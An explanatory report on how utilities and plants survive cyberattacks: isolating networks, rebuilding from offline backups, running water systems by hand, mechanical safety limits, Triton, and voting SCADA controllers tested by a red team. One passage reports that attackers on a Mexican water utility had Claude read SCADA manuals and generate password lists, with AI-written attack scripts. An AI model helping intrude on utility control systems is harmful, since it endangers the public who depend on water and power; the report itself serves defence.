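They recommend drawing one boundary around all the sites. A company that owns its communication lines can reserve particular fibres, or wavelengths of light within a fibre, for control traffic. A company that rents capacity from a telephone company should treat that network as hostile and encrypt everything that crosses it, using a dedicated device at each end rather than the encryption built into the OT equipment.

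Encryption can stop the telephone company, or an intruder in its network, from reading or altering commands, but it can't stop the line from failing. That is a serious gap because CISA tells operators to expect unreliable telecommunications in the crisis they are preparing for. The joint guide suggests an emergency plan to maintain connectivity. If connectivity is lost anyway, each site has to run on its own local programming, as the Polish wind and solar farms did, or have people there to operate it.

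### When the attacker was inside before the cut

Isolation is least useful against an attacker who has finished preparing. Cutting outside links a few hours before the 2016 attack near Kyiv would have made no difference, because the malware ran on a timer and did not need them. An AI agent running on a computer inside the plant would not need them either, although the most capable models require far more computing power than a control room usually has.

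The Australian Signals Directorate gives four situations in which an operator should be able to rebuild completely:

- The attacker acted before the isolation, or left something that acts after it.
- The isolation is not fully effective.
- Staff have little confidence that they can remove the attacker.
- The ordinary backups are missing or no longer trustworthy.

Low confidence is likely to be common in OT because many controllers keep few logs. Investigators may find one altered program and be unable to tell whether there is a second. Replacing everything from a trusted copy avoids the need to find every change, provided the copy is clean.

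Whether a backup can be trusted depends on when it was made. The attackers who hit Ukrainian power companies in 2015 had probably been in the companies' networks for more than six months. A company that backs up its systems every week and keeps the latest 12 copies would have nothing from before such a break-in. It also needs much older copies, such as the control programs from when the plant was commissioned and the firmware (the basic software built into a device) as the manufacturer supplied it. Engineers can then compare old and new, and ask someone to account for each difference. An old copy lacks legitimate changes made since, so they also need a written record of those changes.

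The copies should be offline, where an attacker on the network can't reach them, and the Australian agency wants operators to test them. A backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete or need a software version the plant no longer has.

Some devices cannot be reloaded, including some of those at the Polish wind and solar farms. The Canadian centre asks operators to identify parts that take a long time to arrive or come from a single supplier, and to keep spares or find another source. The Australian agency adds that spares should be kept close to where crews will need them. Each spare also needs its own checked firmware and settings, because a working device still has to be configured for the equipment it controls.

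### Maersk and the server in Ghana

The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild almost its entire office network in 2017 after an attack with malware called NotPetya. Russian military hackers had spread the malware through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it wrecked computers around the world within hours. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 article in *Wired*, Maersk's staff took more than two hours to disconnect the company's global network, which was too late to prevent the damage.

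Maersk had recent backups of most of its servers, but not of its domain controllers, the servers that manage logins. Its roughly 150 domain controllers constantly copied data to one another, so losing any one of them wouldn't matter. NotPetya destroyed all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline before the attack.

The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, and nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa, so an employee flew to Nigeria with a hard drive and handed it to a colleague, who took it to the recovery team in England. Jim Hagemann Snabe, then Maersk's chair, said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Staff used manual processes to keep much of the cargo moving in the meantime.

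Having 150 domain controllers protected Maersk against a broken machine or a fire, but not against malware that could reach them all. The server in Ghana survived because it was disconnected, as an offline backup is by design. Maersk also had to restore its systems in the right order, because restored servers were of limited use until the company could again check who was allowed to use them.

A plant's recovery could be harder than Maersk's in two ways. Maersk's staff could buy a replacement laptop from a shop, but controllers and relays may take months to arrive. NotPetya also did its damage visibly and all at once, so Maersk knew that a server that was offline that day had not been infected. If the attackers had spent six months quietly adding accounts to the directory, the copy in Ghana would have contained them too.

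### The order of rebuilding and the return of trust

The Australian agency advises operators to identify the minimum they need to restore a critical function, and to prioritize the backups and spares required for it. The restored function may operate very differently from normal. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery* describes the same approach in Britain, where the NCSC separates a first recovery to "minimum viable operations" from the longer return to normal.

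At a water works, staff might first cut the outside links, because an attacker who is still connected can compromise each system as staff restore it. They would then prepare a clean laptop that has never been on the plant's network and use it to reload the switches, followed by the controllers for the main pumps and chlorine dosing. Once those were working, they would rebuild the operators' screens and a small local login service. The database of past readings and the link to the billing office can wait for weeks.

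Staff at the smaller Polish heat plant blamed a contractor, skipped the first step, and reloaded their controllers while the attacker was still in the network.

Operators have to check a rebuilt system before they can trust it. The Canadian centre wants them to verify patches and settings before reconnecting, and to search for intruders who leave no malware to find because they use valid logins and the system's own tools. Operators should restore full service only after checking performance, safety and how the systems work together. At the water works, an engineer could compare each controller's program with the offline copy, then send someone to check that the gauge on the tank matches the reading on the screen.

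These checks give the owner grounds for restoring links one at a time, starting with the most useful and least exposed, and watching each for a while before restoring the next. They can't prove that the attacker has gone. How thorough they need to be depends on how much harm the system could do if the attacker is still there, so a chlorine dosing controller needs closer checking than a lobby display.

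The NCSC also urges organizations to practise rebuilding from backups, and considers realistic simulations more useful than tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a scenario. A practice rebuild would expose a gap like Maersk's missing backup, while people in a tabletop exercise could easily assume that the backup existed.

### The risks of staying isolated

The joint guide lists three risks of isolation. Systems fall behind on security patches, outside specialists can no longer see what is happening on the network, and staff have to carry data in and out on USB sticks and other removable media, which may be infected.

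The risks make one another worse. Without a network, a plant has to bring in patches on removable media such as USB sticks. Careful operators first scan each stick on a separate machine, but the guide notes that this machine may also stop receiving updates. After two months it might not recognize new malware. Meanwhile, the monitoring company that would normally spot odd behaviour can no longer see the network.

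Missed patches pose a much greater risk once an isolated system reconnects and outsiders can reach it again. AI adds to this risk because attackers can use it to find and exploit old flaws quickly. After three months of isolation, an operator should plan time to install and test three months of patches before restoring the links.

Disconnecting can also hurt the people who depend on a service. In late July 2026, Britain's CAF Bank suspended its online services because of a flaw in a supplier's software. Plumb (2026), in *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks*, reports that the suspension prevented the charities the bank serves from paying their staff. Because the bank's service is largely online, taking it offline is closer to shutting it down than to isolating it.

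### What CISA's assessments have found so far

CISA began pilot assessments of operators' ability to work in isolation in May 2026, but it has not announced any findings. In November, Andersen said that CISA had identified about 100 companies for a first round of talks, and that many of the talks had included CI Fortify assessments. He declined to name the companies. *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) quotes him as calling the talks "really really good conversations", which doesn't show whether any of the companies could run alone for a week.

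CISA may struggle to assess many more. Its regional offices, which are key to the work, lost staff to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations, although the administration has approved 329 new hires across the agency. In September, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was ending six other free assessments because of its workload.

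Money is another obstacle. Richard Forno of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, told CSO Online that the plan requires "a ton of resources on hot standby" (equipment that is running and ready to take over) and that many companies won't pay for it. He also thinks most of CI Fortify repeats long-standing advice on business continuity and disaster recovery. If he is right, the advice is sound, but many operators haven't followed it despite having had years to do so.

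CISA chose its 100 companies by picking those that appeared both on a list of the companies most important to the country and in intelligence about what attackers seem to value. That is a sensible use of a small staff, but a small town's water utility may appear in neither. According to Plumb, a coordinated attack disrupted control systems at water utilities in Minnesota in the week the joint guide came out.

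## Running the plant by hand

A water works that no longer trusts its control network can still send someone to start the pump. Manual fallback is operation by people at the equipment, without the usual automated or remote control, and it is how Ukrainian crews restored power in 2015. It depends on four conditions:

- Workers can operate the equipment where it stands. Many pumps have a switch marked "hand", "off" and "auto", but the "hand" setting is only useful if its wiring bypasses the controller.
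- Workers can check readings without the network, for example from a mechanical pressure gauge on the pipe.
- The owner has enough trained people to reach every site as often as it needs.
- A physical buffer, such as a full water tower, keeps the service going while they travel and work out what is wrong.

A town with large tanks can manage with fewer people, because each site can wait longer for a visit. If the tanks are small and there are too few people, the town can lose its supply even if every pump has a working switch.

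### The attacks of July 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota, and utilities in other states reported similar trouble. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes how the attackers reached controllers exposed on the internet, changed their network addresses and set new passwords. Operators could no longer monitor the equipment, and in some cases it stopped working.

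The harm depended partly on what each controller did. If it only reported a tank level, the town lost a reading, but if it ran a pump, the pump could stop. The FBI and EPA say the harm also depended on whether each utility could switch to manual operation.

Counts of the victims vary because they measure different things. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) cites a Center for Strategic and International Studies tally of public reports, which found 36 cases in Minnesota and 19 in eight other states. CISA counted more than 100 exposed water systems attacked nationwide in July, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*. Many of these towns did not lose water service. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*, explain that Minnesota officials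 called a system "impacted" once investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not service stopped.

The most damaging case was in Clayton County, Georgia, where attackers locked out the operators and shut down a pump station. Straight Arrow's *12 states, 100 towns* reports that pressure fell and the utility told its nearly 300,000 customers to boil their water. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* cites a Minnesota law enforcement memo that says the attackers were trying to contaminate drinking water this way.

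### Braham's water tower

Of Minnesota's cities, Braham, with about 1,700 people, came closest to running out of water. On Monday morning a plant operator noticed that the water tower needed filling but the well wasn't working. "There was power," Mayor Nate George told MPR News (*Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems*, 2026), but nothing was directing the water. The city asked residents to use less, and the tower supplied them while staff worked on the plant.

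Published accounts give different dates for the outage. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* puts it on 13 July, but MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026) covered it on Monday 27 July and cites a notice the city had issued at about 9:30 that morning. The state's dates for the wider attack also fit 27 July. 13 July is probably a mistake, perhaps because it was also a Monday.

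The length of the outage is easier to reconcile. George said in a statement that staff had isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities*, 2026). WaterWorld says the plant was offline for nearly two hours, which could include the time before staff understood the problem. WNOV (2026) says only that the water was back "by Monday night", which fits both figures. The plant was therefore down for between 90 minutes and two hours, and the request to save water lasted somewhat longer.

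McLaughlin (2026) says in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that workers restored the flow after taking manual control of the pump, while the mayor's statement mentions a backup. Staff may have done both, running the pump by hand while they reloaded its controller.

Manual operation lasted much longer than the outage. The University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) reports that a week later the plant was still disconnected from the internet and the city's two public works employees were running it by hand. They had to go to the plant to make any change to the treatment. George said that hiring another person would strain the budget.

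Braham's tower usually holds enough drinking water for two days, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). But that morning the tower was already due for a refill, and the city worried that it would run dry. A utility can count only on the water in its tank when an attack begins, and an attacker who can read the tank level can wait until it is low.

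### Plymouth's lift stations

Plymouth, a suburb of Minneapolis with about 80,000 residents, had more sites to look after. At about 12:30 on Monday morning, 14 lift stations went offline and two water towers stopped sending pressure readings. A lift station pumps sewage up to a higher pipe so it can flow on towards treatment. Michael Thompson, the city's public works director, told CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026) that crews disconnected the systems from outside networks and "just went to a full manual operation".

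Crews visited the towers and lift stations in person to make sure they were working. The public accounts don't show how many pumps the crews had to start and how many only needed checking. The city restored communications on Tuesday afternoon, according to the City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026), so the crews had covered the 16 sites for about a day and a half. Water levels and quality were unaffected.

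A lift station's buffer is the empty space in the pipes. Sewage keeps arriving after the pump stops and gradually fills that space. Thompson said it could then have backed up into basements. A water utility can ask residents to use less water, as Braham did, but heavy rain may still fill the sewers.

Two other Minnesota cities, South St. Paul and Maple Plain, lost some automated controls but kept their water and wastewater services running with contingency procedures. Maple Plain declared a local emergency on 27 July and ended it two days later (City of Maple Plain, 2026).

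CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* (2026) credits quick use of manual overrides and backup water with preventing flooding and contamination. That fits Braham and Plymouth, but Minnesota was a fairly easy test. The attackers mostly cut off remote monitoring and control, and operators knew something was wrong because readings stopped or a pump didn't start. Operators would have had a harder time if the screens had kept showing normal values. In Braham, the attackers also didn't change the treatment chemicals. City administrator Kevin Stahl told WNOV that staff have to be in the plant to change chemical feed rates.

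### Who was responsible, and whether AI was involved

*Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said US intelligence agencies are confident that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps was behind the campaign. As of 10 August, the agencies had not formally attributed the campaign, partly because they were still debating which group within the Guard was responsible. President Trump said he didn't think Iran was behind it.

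Accounts also differ on whether anyone claimed the attacks. CSIS says that the CyberAv3ngers, a group believed to be linked to the Guard, claimed responsibility, but McLaughlin reported on 12 August that the group had not. The assessment that Iran was responsible is well supported, but as of August the government had not officially confirmed it.

No published evidence shows that the attackers used AI in Minnesota. The FBI and EPA alert doesn't mention it, and CSIS describes basic attacks on default passwords and exposed equipment. A later federal warning concerned an AI-generated script for attacking a type of controller involved in that summer's incidents, but it doesn't show that anyone used the script in Minnesota.

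The evidence is much stronger for an attack on a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico, part of the campaign against Mexican government bodies that began in December 2025. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Dragos analysed 350 artifacts from that intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attackers had Claude read SCADA vendors' manuals and produce lists of passwords to try.

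Minnesota is therefore a useful test of manual fallback in many towns at once, whether or not AI wrote the code. If attackers could reach more than 30 systems in two days with simple methods, AI might enable them to cause serious trouble just by helping them find more exposed controllers, without making them much more skilled.

### Paper, gauges and retired workers

The water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota, also fell back on manual work in March 2026, four months before the Minnesota attacks. Staff found ransomware on 14 March and used manual procedures, including reading gauges by hand, for about 16 hours, according to StateScoop. The city said the plant stayed operational and the water remained safe. The Record's *North Dakota water treatment plant reports March ransomware attack* quotes a city spokesperson as saying the attackers left a letter on a screen but made no direct demand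 for money.

Sixteen hours is two ordinary shifts, so Minot needed people who could work without the usual screens through at least one shift change. Those sixteen hours did not show whether they could keep this up for a month.

In March 2019 a ransomware attack hit 22,000 computers at the aluminium company Norsk Hydro, across 170 sites in 40 countries, as Joe Tidy reported for the BBC in *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m* (2019). The company had to stop some production lines and switched others to manual operation, which retired workers came back to help run.

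Hydro said that its smelters kept producing with more manual work, while several plants that shape the metal stopped temporarily because they could not connect to their production systems. A week after the attack, most of the extruded aluminium division was running at 70 to 80% of normal, but the division's building systems unit was almost at a standstill. A worker may be able to run a press by hand and still not know which customer's order to make next, so paper copies of orders and machine settings are part of manual fallback in a factory.

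### How many crews a town needs

Suppose a town has 16 remote sites, as Plymouth does, and each needs a 45-minute visit every four hours (the visit times are invented). The visits take 16 × 0.75 = 12 crew-hours every four hours, so the town needs three crews on duty around the clock, not counting travel time.

If each visit also requires 15 minutes of driving, the total rises to 16 crew-hours and the town needs four crews. If rain then fills the lift stations twice as fast and each needs a visit every two hours, the town needs eight. The number of crews needed equals the number of sites times the hours per visit (including travel), divided by the hours between visits.

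A town can cover a night or two with overtime, but a longer period needs many more people. Keeping three crews on duty at all times takes 504 crew-hours a week. If each crew works 40 hours, that requires 13 crews, or 26 people working in pairs, assuming nobody is sick or on holiday. In Braham, keeping just one person at the plant at all times would require each of the town's two public works employees to work 84 hours a week.

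Many small towns would therefore turn to contractors, who may already be working for a neighboring town. In the next table, each town has 16 sites and needs three crews, again not counting travel. Each town has one crew of its own, and all of them rely on the same contractor, which has four crews.

| Towns attacked at once | Crews needed | Crews available | Time between visits to each site |
|---|---|---|---|
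| 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 hours |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 hours |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | About 5 hours |
| 5 | 15 | 9 | About 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 10 | 30 | 14 | About 8 hours 35 minutes |

Each town's plan works when it is tested alone. But if five towns that share a contractor are attacked at once, a lift station that overflows after five hours will overflow between crew visits, even if the contractor divides its crews fairly. The towns could avoid this by hiring more people, enlarging the tanks or deciding in advance which sites can wait.

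Sharing a contractor may also make simultaneous attacks more likely. The FBI and EPA found that third parties had provided similar network setups to several victims, so an attacker who succeeds at one customer may be able to repeat the attack at many others. Those customers may then all call the company that installed the vulnerable equipment for help. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* advises each utility to keep its own secure copy of its controller programs, so the installer doesn't hold the only one.

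### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

The staffing sum is right only if whoever arrives at the pump knows what to do. Automation can cause skill loss by taking over the work that kept people in practice, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). AI assistants can cause the same loss in people who diagnose faults.

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" that designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, yet leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operators' main jobs are then to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Watching gives them little practice at control, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the process clumsily, for example by overcorrecting so that it swings from too high to too low.

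Operators also lose knowledge of the process. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and they recall that knowledge more easily if they use it often. An operator who has been controlling a process all morning also knows what it has just been doing, while someone who takes over suddenly has to work this out first, with less time to think.

Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but they have had less practice. Bainbridge noted that former manual operators monitored the first automated plants, which were "riding on their skills", and that later generations would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

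Hydro's retired workers fit this argument well, as does the age of the water workforce, which Bonnie Keeler of the University of Minnesota lists among the sector's difficulties. But these cases don't show how much skill anyone had lost, and Minnesota's crews seem to have taken over without much trouble. Pumps and tanks are slow and fairly simple, and small utilities get practice from ordinary failures. McLaughlin describes operators dealing with storms, breakdowns and squirrels that chew through wires.

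Aviation has better measurements. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments.

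This supports what Bainbridge says about knowledge more than what she says about physical control. If the same is true at water plants, operators may remember how to turn a valve long after forgetting which valve to turn and when. A drill that only checks whether they can turn the valve would miss the more serious loss of knowledge.

Practice helps people keep these skills. In *Counteracting Skill Decay*, Kluge and Frank (2014) taught people to start up a simulated wastewater plant and tested them again later. Those who had practised in between did better than those who had no refresher. A simulation is easier than a real emergency, but the result supports the FBI and EPA's advice to practise manual operation and to test backups and standby systems routinely.

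Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Where that is unsafe, she recommended simulators, though these can't reproduce unforeseen faults. A water utility could have each new operator run a pump station by hand for an afternoon, with the screen off and an experienced colleague beside them. A harder drill would leave the screen on but show some false readings.

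### Work that people cannot take over

Training doesn't help when a task is too fast for a person to do. The small island grid described earlier has 0.8 seconds to disconnect customers after it loses a quarter of its supply, and an operator could barely read the alarm in that time. Operators can only help beforehand, for example by reducing imports.

Other tasks are easy to do by hand once, but there are too many of them. If an attacker changes the settings of 50,000 home batteries and each takes five minutes to reset, resetting them all takes more than 4,000 hours. A hundred technicians would spend over 40 hours each, not counting travel. If the batteries need new instructions every few minutes to keep a grid balanced, no number of technicians could keep up by hand.

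Some processes are too unstable for manual control. NASA's experimental X-29 aircraft depended on computers that adjusted its control surfaces up to 40 times a second, because it would not fly steadily without them. Some chemical reactions are also unstable, though on a longer timescale. They give off heat, which speeds them up, and once they produce heat faster than the cooling can remove it, an operator can't regain control by opening a valve.

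People can sometimes control such a process by hand if its owner runs it more slowly or at lower output. Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever it cost, for failures that come fast and without warning in a process that can't be shut down. If nobody could build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, the process should not be built.

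## Safety limits that do not depend on trusted software

An automatic response that acts faster than any operator is useful only if an attacker can't switch it off. An owner who assumes a breach must allow that any command could come from the intruder and any reading could be false. The most dependable devices for stopping a tank from bursting in those conditions contain no software.

### Springs, floats and small pumps

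A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure in the vessel pushes harder than the spring. The valve then opens and lets gas or liquid out. It has no network connection, so an attacker would have to visit the plant to interfere with it.

The relief valve also has to be large enough. In an example from Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Pressure System Design Guidance* (2025), a regulator lowers the pressure of gas from a nitrogen cylinder filled to 2,265 pounds per square inch (about 156 bar). The designer checks whether the relief valve can release gas as fast as a failed regulator would let it through.

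An attacker can cause several failures at once that would almost never coincide by accident, which complicates this check. Suppose three computer-controlled valves can each feed 100 kg of gas an hour into a vessel, and its relief valve can release 150 kg an hour. The relief valve is large enough if one of the three sticks open, but not if an attacker opens all of them. A much larger relief valve may not solve the problem, because Los Alamos warns that a greatly oversized one can chatter (open and close rapidly) and fail. Using narrower inlet pipes to limit the flow might work better.

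A mechanical stop is a piece of metal that prevents a part from moving past a set position. It could keep a cooling valve at least 20% open whatever the controller commands. A hard-wired interlock uses a switch and ordinary wiring to block an action under dangerous conditions. For example, a separate float switch can cut power to a tank's fill pump when the level gets too high, so an attacker who has taken over the pump's controller still can't make the tank overflow.

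Engineers can also choose a pump that is too small to deliver a dangerous dose. Suppose a water works treats 100,000 litres an hour, normally adds 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre and must never exceed 4 milligrams (the figures are invented). A pump that delivers at most 400 grams an hour can't exceed the limit at that flow, even if an attacker runs it at full speed. But if the attacker also cuts the water flow to 10,000 litres an hour, the same pump delivers 40 milligrams per litre. So the works also needs an interlock that cuts the dosing pump's power when the flow drops.

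The small pump has a drawback too. If dirty river water uses up more chlorine and needs 6 milligrams per litre, the works has to cut its output by a third.

### Safety instrumented systems

Some dangers are too complicated for a float switch to detect. For example, a reactor might be safe with a high temperature or a low coolant flow, but not with both. Plants with such processes often have a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, controllers and valves separate from those that run the process day to day. Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems?* explains that this system checks whether the process is within set limits and, if not, raises alarms and brings the plant to a safe state.

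International standards grade each safety function from level 1 to level 4 according to how reliably it must work. A level 2 function, for example, must work at least 99 of every 100 times the plant needs it. Engineers multiply the failure rates of the separate layers of protection to estimate how often an accident would get past all of them.

That multiplication assumes the layers fail by chance. *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks* (Wright, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reviews six hazard analysis methods and finds that all of them assume the safety controls work and that nobody can alter them. It advises giving "no or low credit" to any safeguard that an attacker could reach through a digital connection. The table applies this advice to a vessel with three layers of protection, using invented failure rates.

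| Layer | Chance of failing by accident | Chance of failing if an attacker controls the networked layers |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm and operator | 1 in 10 | Certain |
| Safety instrumented system | 1 in 100 | Certain |
| Relief valve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| All three layers | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

An attacker who can reach the alarm and the safety controllers makes the vessel 1,000 times more likely to burst once the pressure rises. The relief valve then provides all the protection, although the original calculation made it seem redundant.

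### Choosing the outcomes that must never happen

No plant can afford a mechanical safeguard for everything. Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government research centre, developed a method for choosing where to fit them, called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, begin by assuming that the attacker has every password, understands the process and has plenty of resources. The team then sets aside the likelihood of an attack and works through four phases:

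1. Choose the outcomes that must never happen. The team agrees how much damage would be unacceptable, lists events that would cause it, removes those that no cyberattack could cause and scores the rest by severity.
2. Map everything the worst events depend on, including suppliers, documents and staff, and look for things the organization trusts without checking.
3. Plan the attack from the adversary's side, including what to change, how to reach it and where to find the necessary information.
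4. Engineer the outcome out, so that no cyberattack can cause it. Where that is impossible or undesirable, find ways to detect the attack, respond to it and recover.

INL calls a measure a "protection" only if it makes it impossible to cause the outcome by cyber means. It counts the float switch as a protection and calls the weaker measures "mitigations".

Idaho National Laboratory's *Stinky Cheese Company* (2020) applies the method to a fictional cheese factory. The factory's pasteurizer heats milk to 73°C and holds it there for 18 seconds. A diversion valve returns milk that is too cool to the raw milk tank. The team looks for attacks on the pasteurizer that would endanger the public and disrupt production for at least three months. It scores four possible events on four criteria and multiplies each score by a weight:

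| Event | Public safety (×3) | Financial loss (×3) | Production (×2) | Reputation (×1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk stays hot too long | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Milk gets too hot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| No pasteurization | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 37 |
| Milk is hot enough, but too briefly | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 31 |

The team chooses the event with the highest score and maps what it depends on. One weak point is a contractor who can log in to the factory remotely. In the planned attack, the adversary breaks into the contractor's home Wi-Fi, infects his workstation and waits for him to connect to the factory. The malware then lowers the temperature setting to about 24°C and sends false readings that look acceptable to the operators' screen. It also falsifies the signals to the diversion valve, so raw milk keeps flowing towards the cheese vat.

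The staff already record the temperature three times per 10-hour shift, but they read it from the screen, so they would write down the false value every time. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, similarly showed normal readings to operators at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while it damaged the centrifuges.

INL's solution is a standalone temperature probe with its own display and no remote connection. Three times a day, staff compare its reading with the one on the screen, and they shut the pasteurizer down if the two differ by more than a set amount. If they keep to the existing timetable, an attack that starts just after a check could run for 4 hours and 40 minutes and let through about 4,700 gallons of raw milk. Staff could probably still catch that milk before it left the factory as cheese.

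The case study lists the probe as a protection, but it doesn't meet INL's own definition, because it only works if someone reads it and acts. A thermostat wired directly to the diversion valve would come much closer, since it would send cold milk back to the tank whatever the controller reported. In *Consequence and INL's CCE*, Peterson (2021) liked much of the method but was disappointed that it is "not primarily a consequence reduction methodology". The cheese factory case supports his criticism, since the team identifies the right outcome to prevent but then relies on a procedure.

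### Triton and the safety controllers that disagreed

In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. CCDCOE's *Triton (2017)* describes the incident as the first attack to target safety instrumented systems.

The security firm FireEye investigated the attack and found that the attacker had gained remote access to an engineering workstation for the safety system, as quoted in CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017). From there, the attacker used malware called Triton to reprogram the system's Triconex controllers. These controllers contain redundant processors that check one another's program code. During the attack the check failed, so some controllers went into a safe state and shut the process down.

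Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that FireEye had "moderate confidence" that the attacker caused the shutdown by accident "while developing the ability to cause physical damage". The Record's *DOJ unseals indictments of four Russian gov't officials for cyberattacks on energy companies* reports that prosecutors linked the attacks between May and September 2017 to two automatic emergency shutdowns.

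As Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* notes, the controller detected an anomaly and behaved as it should. But the check compared the processors with one another, so it could catch code that differed between them. If the attacker had loaded the same working code into all of them, the check would probably have passed, and the plant would have kept running with its safety controllers under the attacker's control.

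The attacker would then have needed to push the process past its limits, and the safety system could not have stopped this. TechTarget's *US indicts Russian nationals for critical infrastructure attacks* says the result could have been an explosion. It also quotes Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, as saying that whoever designed the malware "was intending to kill people". Lee is inferring the intent, but data theft is an unlikely reason to disable a safety system. A spring-loaded relief valve would still have opened, whatever Triton did to the controllers. But it could not have shut off a fuel line, which plants commonly rely on their safety systems to do.

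FireEye later found the same attackers at a second critical infrastructure facility, and prosecutors say they also targeted US companies in 2018, without success.

Triconex controllers have a physical key switch that must be in the "program" position for normal reprogramming. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises owners to remove the key, lock it away, and set an alarm for when the switch is in that position. It also advises cleaning any laptop that has been on another network before connecting it to the safety network. These steps are inexpensive and would make a repeat attack harder. But the controller's software reads the key's position, so the switch offers less protection once malware is inside the controller.

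### Controllers that outvote a compromised member

A plant could also run several control computers and have them vote on commands, so that it still follows the right command if an attacker controls one of them. Engineers call this Byzantine fault tolerance. In a Byzantine fault, a computer may do anything, including sending contradictory messages to the others.

A group of computers generally needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f compromised ones, so it needs four to tolerate one. Three of the four must agree on each decision, which lets the group still decide if the compromised computer does not respond. Any two sets of three share at least two computers. At least one of those two is uncompromised and will not approve contradictory commands.

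Three computers would not be enough if one were compromised. The group would have to act when any two agreed, in case the third did not respond. But two pairs might have only the compromised computer in common, and it could approve "open the breaker" with one of the other computers and "keep it closed" with the other.

A patient attacker may eventually capture a second computer. To prevent this, designers can take each computer down in turn and reload it from a clean copy. If k computers may be reloading at once, the total number of computers needed rises to 3f + 2k + 1. With one computer compromised and one reloading, the system needs six, and four must agree on each decision. Four honest computers are always available, and any two sets of four share at least two computers.

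Some designs need fewer computers because they rely on additional safeguards. *Highly Available Smart Grid Control Centers through Intrusion Tolerance* (2012) proposes 2f + 1 + k computers for a grid control centre. Using fewer computers is worthwhile only if the attacker can't get past those safeguards.

### The attack on Spire

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and two companies built Spire, a SCADA system that uses this kind of voting. *Deploying Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA for the Power Grid* (Babay, Schultz and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2017 test in which an experienced team from Sandia National Laboratories attacked Spire and a commercial SCADA system that followed NIST-recommended practices.

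The attackers started on a simulated office network. Within a few hours they had crossed the firewall into the commercial system's control network, copied a PLC's memory and taken control of the PLC by loading a modified configuration. The attackers also sent false updates to the operator's screen after the organizers gave them direct access to the control network.

Spire had four main control computers, enough to tolerate one compromise but not to support automatic reloading. The attackers spent a couple of hours trying to break in from the office network, reported that they could not see any of the system, and asked for direct access to its control network. They spent two days there trying to impersonate machines and flood the network with traffic, but neither attack worked.

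On the third day, the organizers gave the attackers an ordinary account on one of the four computers, along with Spire's source code. The attackers stopped the communication software on that computer, which had no effect on the rest of the system, and then tried modified versions. Finally, the organizers gave them full administrator access to the computer. They still couldn't disrupt Spire, even though the rules barred its developers from intervening.

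The developers reported these results themselves, and they acknowledge that the attackers might have done damage with more time. They also credit much of the outcome to ordinary precautions, such as blocking unnecessary traffic and connecting the PLC by a direct cable. They think that without these precautions, the attackers could probably have at least disabled the system without touching the voting software. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the difference between the two systems came from voting.

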